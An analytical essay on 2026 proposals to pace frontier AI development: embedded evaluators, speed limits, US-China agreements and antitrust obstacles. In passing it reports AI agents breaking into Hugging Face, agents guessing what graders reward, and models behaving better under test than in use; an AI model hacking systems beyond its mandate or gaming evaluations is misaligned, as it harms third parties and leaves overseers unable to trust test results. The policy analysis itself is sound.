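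The administration took up the idea and then hesitated. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation covering the companies that build the most advanced models. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, attributes the order's failure to phone calls to Trump from the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, who objected that it would entrench the top three laboratories. In early September, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials were still weighing two models for a regulator, both run by industry.

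### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's next proposal, in September 2026, covered the period before a model is finished. He asked every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trained them. Amodei considered this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He committed Anthropic to it immediately and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

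The precedent comes from American bank regulators, who station examiners inside the largest banks to read internal reports and question staff throughout the year. A large bank's staff understand its risks better than any outsider does, and on-site examiners can narrow that gap.

Examiners who work inside a company do not always find out what it is doing. In 2012 about 65 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase when its traders in London lost some $6 billion on positions that the bank had largely kept from the examiners. Even when supervisors see a problem, they may not make the company fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as comparable banks, but the supervisors had not forced it to act on them.

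Anthropic's scheme began on 15 October 2026 with six people from METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They received office space, company computers and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears evaluators who also work with other companies might leak the architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a good enough reason.

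METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can demand cuts in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to the same kind of cuts. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic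 and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic appears to have made concessions during the talks.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest $1 billion or more over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture while conceding that pooled or government money would be better. Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators need independence, expertise, sufficient access and freedom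 to publish, and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. The Accenture contract is hard to reconcile with that standard, especially since Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

METR comes much closer to meeting it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and public money. But the New Indian Express column points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, has objected that METR and Anthropic share investors and staff.

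The team also has only six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that this is too few to audit a frontier lab, and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He would treat their findings as those of a pilot project, which seems right.

An embedded outside evaluator who was free to read across teams might have connected the early signs in May with the outage in July. But to prevent the July break-in, the evaluator would also have had to notice that nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning, and persuade OpenAI to start. Tom's Hardware reports that, as of mid-October, OpenAI had not presented a plan for evaluators of its own.

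### From testing models to limiting speed

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that the law cover the pace of development too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases future legislation on five principles:

1. Risk assessment requirements
2. Testing and auditing
3. Embedded evaluators
4. Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. Pacing the frontier of AI

Risk assessments and testing carry over from the laws Anthropic had already backed and from the June plan. Making embedded evaluators a legal principle would hold competitors to the obligation Anthropic had accepted for itself.

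Speed limits and pacing go well beyond June's FAA-style plan, under which automated research was one of four risks testers would look for in a model before release. A speed limit would restrict the research itself, so a company could break the law with a model it never sold. Inspectors would need to follow a laboratory's work from week to week, so the proposal depends heavily on embedded evaluators. Any such law would also need a way to measure speed. Keeping model architecture from METR matters more here than in a safety test, because a new design may be why capabilities have jumped.

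Amodei still opposes a halt, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build advanced AI and that companies can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company can best pull competitors towards better safety practices when it leads the field, but its lead also speeds the field up. He said Anthropic had taken first voluntary steps towards all five principles and hoped to make them more formal. A legal duty would matter most when keeping to the principles threatened Anthropic's lead.

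### What governments have put in place

The United States has a voluntary version of pre-release testing, and even that nearly failed. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order giving the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their release. The draft ruled out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) recounts that he called off the signing about an hour before the ceremony, saying the order might get in the way of the American lead. The Washington Post reported that Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had talked him out of it. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk and Meta denied this and said the conversations came after Trump's decision. Gulf News also reports that companies had lobbied to cut the 90 days to 14.

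CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a later order asked companies to share previews of powerful new models, and that officials completed the framework in August. The government can have a model for up to 30 days. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, the first it had placed in its "critical" category for hacking ability. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test for or what result would worry them.

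Although review is voluntary, officials intervened twice in the summer to restrict or delay frontier models, Axios reports, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government can therefore already hold a model back, but it has published no standard for when it will do so. Amodei's plan would expand the government's formal powers but limit the grounds for using them, which gives companies that fear arbitrary treatment their own reason to want such a law.

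On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, in the Hindustan Times, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

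Each company that signed the accord promised four layers of control, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, as will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and see that managers fix any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They left open whether the steps should become law, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

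Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

The accord provides only weak verification for arms control. It sets no limit on what companies may build. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes, and the auditors report to the company's own board. A government trying to reassure a foreign rival about its own companies would have no evidence to offer. Companies' internal checks can also fail. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems.

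The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

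That is close to the power Amodei wanted for Washington, but developers do not need approval under European law before they release a model, so the Commission would usually act afterwards. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Companies might argue that this exemption covers an incident like July's, even when the agents cause damage outside the laboratory. European officials can keep a model out of Europe, but they have much less influence over what an American company trains and uses at home.

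### Regulatory capture and antitrust

The companies that would have to obey these rules helped to propose them, which invites the charge of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. AI seems prone to this because the leading laboratories know most about frontier models, so a regulator will need their staff, tests and definitions of danger. Certification would also burden start-ups more than large companies. Developers of open-weight models may be unable to comply at all if the rules depend on a company being able to withdraw its product.

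Pacing makes the charge more serious, because a rule that slows every company at the frontier also preserves their ranking and lets the leaders go on selling the models they have. When Amodei made his case, Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion. Even the FAA is an awkward model, because it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

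The New Indian Express column gives a weak reply to the concern about regulatory capture. It says that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March and that companies rarely capture a regulator that is punishing them, but Anthropic could be out of favour at the Pentagon and still write the tests for a new agency. A more persuasive reply is that the proposals cover only a small class of models and would leave most start-ups alone, though that class will grow if the government has to keep lowering a compute threshold.

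A better reply is that AI agents can harm people who are not their customers. Sacks argues that companies need no permission to slow down, and that legal liability already makes misaligned models expensive. Other executives add that customers will abandon agents that misbehave. But Hugging Face, which the agents attacked in July, was not the customer using them, and no customer's choice would have protected it. Liability applies in such cases, but companies pay only after the harm is done, and none could compensate the victims of a large enough disaster.

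Lobbying has also shaped the present system. If the reports are right, heads of very large technology companies helped stop a voluntary review in May and a self-regulatory body in August. Stigler's argument applies as much to the absence of rules as to their content. It is strongest against arrangements where companies choose and pay their own inspectors, such as the accord and the Accenture contract, and weaker against a public regulator with its own staff and budget. Hassabis's body falls in between, and would be safer from industry influence if it assigned testers to companies and were funded by a compulsory levy.

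American antitrust law creates a separate obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train smaller models or delay their releases, they could be breaking the law, even if their motives were good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging" and need government support.

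Antitrust law still allows each company to slow down on its own, admit evaluators and publish their findings. Competitors can normally agree on safety tests too, provided they do not use the tests to shut others out. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, and he was probably right about measures like these. Legal difficulties begin when competitors agree on how fast each may develop AI.

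Congress could grant an antitrust exemption for that, but it would then be trusting the companies to use it only for safety. If Congress set the limit itself, the companies would need no agreement with each other. They may lawfully lobby for such a limit together, since the Supreme Court held in 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to campaign jointly for legislation. A statute would also bind companies unwilling to slow down voluntarily, though not developers in China. Trump said he cancelled even the voluntary order in May because he feared losing to them.

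## Amodei's ladder of agreements between rival governments

An American law on the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese laboratories. Amodei addressed this problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Its last part describes possible agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments, from most to least feasible.

Four days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly resigned from Anthropic. Gibson's (2026) *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* reports that he accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. When the essay appeared, Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Hassabis supported it too. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier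 Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and none of the three said what pace would be slow enough.

In Amodei's three-step plan, each company lets in embedded evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He does not insist on that order. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, while training continues.

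In January 2026, Amodei thought the third step was close to hopeless. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that he then called slowing or stopping AI fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He saw no way to enforce a halt, and so no way to persuade them. By September, the Hugging Face incident and faster progress had changed his view of the danger, and he had also come to think that extra time was worth having. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use, because studying that year's models for deception or cyberattacks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers could use another year or two to learn how to prevent it.

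None of this removes the doubt Amodei had in January about what authoritarian states would agree to, so he asks them for much less than a halt.

### A ban on using AI for biological weapons

The agreement Amodei considers most feasible would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", ABC News reports. His example is producing biological weapons, or allowing users to produce them. He hoped Trump and Xi would agree on this when they met later that month.

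Neither government would give up much. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to, partly because they are slow and unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own population. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a chatbot helps a terrorist build them. *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, by 龙玥, reports that Amodei told CBS he wakes up every day to reports of people trying to develop such weapons with Anthropic's models. He added that biology students complain about how much the models refuse to answer. The refusals therefore hinder some legitimate researchers, but Anthropic already accepts this voluntarily.

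The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that were presented as civilian drug research centres and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik,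 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence laboratories. Inspections would have been difficult because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax.

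An AI clause would add almost nothing to the convention's requirements. The convention covers biological weapons however a state designs them, so a state that used AI to make one would already be in breach. The clause would not make that breach easier to detect either, because outsiders cannot see what users ask a model that a military laboratory runs on its own closed network. An accident and a defector exposed the Soviet programme, and AI could make both less likely by letting a smaller staff do the same work.

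The clause could do more to prevent private misuse. Members of the convention must already stop anyone on their territory from making these weapons, but each decides how. Governments could agree to require every developer to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge, make them refuse to share it, watch for customers who repeatedly try to get it, and report serious attempts.

A foreign government could check part of this from home. Its biologists could ask a rival's public models dangerous questions and record the answers, and a model that helped them would be evidence of a breach. The testers would need to keep their questions secret, because a good set amounts to a list of what a weapon-maker needs to know. They could not test versions that a company keeps for itself.

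Open-weight models are the hardest case, because users can retrain them to stop refusing dangerous requests. An effective clause would have to require developers to keep the dangerous knowledge out of these models, or forbid them to publish models that have it. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so such a clause would burden China more than the United States. If the negotiators exempted open-weight models to get a quick agreement, it would not cover the models a careful terrorist would choose.

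Even so, the ban seems worth having, and Amodei is probably right that it would be the easiest agreement to reach. It would hinder amateurs and give the two governments a reason to compare test results, but it would not slow the race between them.

### Common tests before release

The next agreement would bar anyone from releasing a powerful model before it has been through certain tests. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological weapons and poor alignment. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei suggests a global standards body might run the scheme but admits it would be hard to give it "real teeth".

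Each side would have to delay every release by some weeks and, more importantly, give up some secrecy. A test showing that a model can break into a power grid reveals a danger, but also a capability that an intelligence agency may want, so each government would be reluctant to let the other's experts watch.

The two governments could avoid this problem if each tested its own companies' models and accepted the other's certificates. Aviation regulators do much the same, and any of them can stop accepting another's certificates. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the planes within a day, while the American regulator still called them safe. A government that doubted an AI certificate could likewise test the released product itself and ban it at home if the results did not match.

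Such checks work only for products on sale. A company could also unintentionally submit a model that behaves better under test than in use, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only to pass it. The agents in the Hugging Face affair spent much of their effort guessing what their grader would reward.

Agreeing on the tests would be difficult. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set a threshold at which a model calls for extra caution, but they share no benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Governments are no closer to a common test. American testing is voluntary and its framework is secret, so Washington cannot currently promise that every American model will be tested. China requires a security assessment for public chatbots, but officials designed it largely to control political content. Both governments would have to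 build new testing systems at home before they had anything to exchange, which explains why Amodei places testing above the weapons ban.

### A speed limit, and the pause beyond it

A limit on how fast AI systems may improve their own successors is harder still. The United States and China would let development continue, but each would give up the option of using automated research to pull ahead quickly. Amodei expects this to be very difficult because of the military incentives. Even a limit within one country needs a definition of speed, which the industry has only begun to work out.

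He compares it with the SALT agreements, which capped missiles. The New Indian Express column objects that satellites could count missile silos, but nobody can count a rate of self-improvement. It cites the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a precedent. The nuclear powers that signed it gave up tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which others could detect from a distance, but kept testing underground, where detection was much less certain.

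Amodei told CBS that embedded evaluators could say what pace they can keep up with, and that this might help set a domestic limit. For an international agreement, the American and Chinese governments would each need someone they trust to have similar access to laboratories in the other country. The Soviet Union eventually accepted American inspectors at its missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. But those inspectors counted and measured missiles, while an AI evaluator would have to read a company's most valuable research.

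The New Indian Express column describes a fourth level, a full global pause. Amodei thinks it unlikely, mainly because compliance would be so hard to verify. In an earlier publication, discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic explained that laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. Anthropic said that the inspection systems behind agreements such as the INF Treaty took decades to build, and that AI does not allow that much time.

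*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would start with the pause. It proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would make small agreements first, hoping that trust will grow. This suits governments that distrust each other, but it may take more time than his own forecast of the danger allows.

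### The missile-cap argument

Amodei argues that a great power could accept a speed limit because slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" and may make AI much safer. He compares this to capping missiles in the Cold War, which he says limited the possible destruction and left each country its deterrent.

The reasoning works well for missiles. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, published estimates that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about three quarters of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy barely any more. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, could therefore leave the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States with 1,054 without making either side feel defenceless, and a cap also saved money.

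A country with 1,000 missiles can deter a country with 1,600, because it only needs enough missiles left after an attack to strike back. AI may have no comparable level that is enough, and nobody has shown that it does. If the better model finds and repairs software flaws faster than the other side can exploit them, the gap between the two sides' models matters more than how capable either one is.

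A limit that slowed both countries equally would not change that gap. Suppose that both make steady progress and China is nine months behind. If both slow to half speed, China stays the same distance behind in capability, but needs eighteen months instead of nine to reach the current US level. Neither side's position gets worse, and researchers have twice as long to study each new generation of models. This is a good case for Amodei's argument, and the strongest one.

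It weakens if progress compounds. With recursive self-improvement, the country with the better AI may improve it faster, so that a lead of months grows into one that no rival can close. A speed limit would deny the leader that lead, which some American officials seem to believe is possible. When Trump rejected a slowdown, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. For someone who believes this, slowing down gives up nearly everything, and the laggard has more to gain from a limit than the leader.

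Amodei agrees with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei never shows how a lead in models becomes military power. A country still has to build the drones, and it can lead on benchmarks while lagging in manufacturing. If Bauschard is right, neither slowing down nor falling slightly behind would do much harm, and the case for keeping a large lead is much weaker. If Amodei is right about the danger, slowing down is low-risk only when both sides really do it.

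The comparison with missiles also leaves out money. Unused missiles earn nothing, whereas frontier models are the main product of companies worth trillions of dollars, and governments count on them for growth and medical research. A speed limit could therefore be very expensive even if it did little strategic harm.

### What happens if a rival cheats

Amodei warns that if democracies held back in the belief that China was doing the same, and China then left the arrangement, China's AI could become powerful enough to make it geopolitically dominant. He proposes starting with agreements that would do little harm if they failed, taking verification seriously, and keeping a lead as insurance.

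Simple arithmetic shows how much insurance the lead provides. If one side slows its progress by a factor *k* while the other secretly continues at full speed, the cheat closes a lead of *L* months in

*L* × *k* / (*k* − 1) months.

If the honest side has a six-month lead and slows to half speed, a cheating side that continues at full speed needs a year to catch up. If the honest side slows to a quarter of normal speed, it takes eight months. A mild limit can therefore work with imperfect inspection, as long as inspectors discover a serious violation within several months and the honest side can speed up again. This assumes that the cheating side's progress stays steady. If self-improvement accelerated it, inspectors would have less time, and how much less would be hardest to predict in the situation the limit is supposed to prevent.

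By the same calculation, democracies that slow down without an agreement can delay by no more than their existing lead before China draws level, however sharply they slow. Amodei estimated in his November essay that US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He hopes that slowing down will provide "an extra year or two". Even a 12-month lead would cover only the bottom of that range, and democracies would have no lead left afterwards. Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary, concludes that an agreement with China is probably indispensable, and criticises Amodei for saying so little about one in November.

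*America First*, a newsletter article, asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI progress alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model and coordination matters only if China could overtake it. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15. But a fivefold advantage in computing gives a lead only as long as the time algorithms take to become five times more efficient. That is about 18 months if training requirements fall threefold each year, and five to seven months at MIRI's higher estimates. The computing shares are national totals and reveal little about any single training run, but they may help explain why a large advantage in chips can produce only a short lead in models.

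### Asking for cooperation while withholding chips

Amodei wants to negotiate with China while denying it advanced chips and the machines that make them. He would also stop Chinese companies from stealing models or distilling them, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. TechRadar quotes him as writing that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to give them room to slow down.

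Chinese state media saw this as the essay's real purpose. According to am730's *Anthropic CEO呼籲控制AI發展速度*, the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for widening the technological gap first and then offering talks on conditions. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that spreading threat narratives and stirring up confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance.

Amodei has two answers to this. One is that without a lead, democracies could not risk slowing down at all while they wait for a deal. The other, which The Indian Express reports, is that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would create more room for both sides to negotiate limits later.

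The Cold War offers some support for combining pressure with talks. Western governments restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union throughout the SALT negotiations. In 1979 NATO decided both to station new missiles in Europe and to offer talks on limiting them. The Soviet delegation walked out when the first missiles arrived in 1983 but returned in 1985, and in the 1987 INF Treaty both sides agreed to destroy all their missiles of that class. NATO's missiles worked as leverage because NATO was willing to give them up. Chip controls could serve the same purpose if Washington offered to relax them in return for verified limits, as Belfield's design would allow. Amodei instead wrote in November of "holding the line" on chip controls while seeking coordination, which gives China little to bargain for.

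The historical record is less encouraging about gaining a lead first and negotiating afterwards. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and signed SALT once it had roughly caught up in missiles. A country that is behind has reason to suspect that any limit will keep it there. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, adds that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were about to gain a decisive advantage, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI.

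A formal model of the race, described in the New Indian Express column, supports the same conclusion. It comes from a preprint by the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI. In the model, two players decide whether to pause, and Amodei fears the outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The model's remedy is to make the laggard more afraid of a catastrophe, which cutting its supply of chips does not do. The model leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that fewer chips would make the sprint too slow to matter, but it suggests that evidence of danger may persuade Beijing more than pressure would. The columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay but only one sentence on sharing incident data with China.

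Amodei's timetable is the hardest part of his answer to defend. Widening the lead would take three to five years, but he feared that a swarm of agents could seize the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the danger, the two governments need at least the easier agreements while the chip controls are still in force and trust is low. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar case before the September talks between the United States and China. It advised American officials to raise loss of control and the pace of development with their Chinese counterparts without expecting a treaty, arguing that it would be foolish not to find out whether China was willing to discuss them.

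## The employees' request for tools to slow automated AI research

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

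The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although some headlines said they did, such as Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The text also doesn't specify what the tools would be, which countries should take part or what pace would be too fast.

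### Who signed, and what they agreed on

*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half came from Anthropic (533), followed by OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). The total soon reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

A comparison with LinkedIn staff numbers, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the signatories at only about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. But many of them were very senior. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote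 OpenAI's 2023 plan for an international authority, also signed. Mowshowitz doesn't name Altman or Hassabis among the key signatories, and he found Musk's xAI conspicuously missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research, published in June, pointed to the need for such tools. Neither company committed to slowing down.

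The statement asked only for preparation, so people who disagreed about what should come next could all sign it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who signed as Vie McCoy opposed stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. He suggested starting with the United States and China alone.

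Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the statement's vague wording. He wrote that "emerging risks" could mean agents that hack another company or machines that displace humanity, and that readers would probably think of the first. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight mentioned in the statement would work against a system that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was right, because a blunter text would have lost signatures. That seems reasonable for a request to start building tools, but it makes the number of signatures weak evidence of how many employees would support a particular limit.

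### Why no company wants to go first

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' reluctance to slow down alone to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated.

Anthropic had made a similar argument in June in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was ahead. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." In November, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

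The dilemma may be less severe between countries than the signatories assumed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could act without waiting for an agreement. That depends on how strict the limits are and how long they last. American companies would still need a law to reassure them about their domestic competitors.

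### The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The June paper is the main public source for the claim that automation is close. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's products and systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark think this is also somewhat too high, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

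Other evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so these results are no reason to expect real training runs to become 52 times faster.

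In a harder test, researchers gave Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Weak supervision alone produced worse results than correct answers did, and the researchers measured how much of that gap the agents closed. Two people closed 23 percent of it in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer well to full-sized models.

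People still do better at choosing what to work on. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

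Even very fast automation of some tasks leaves the others to hold research back. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

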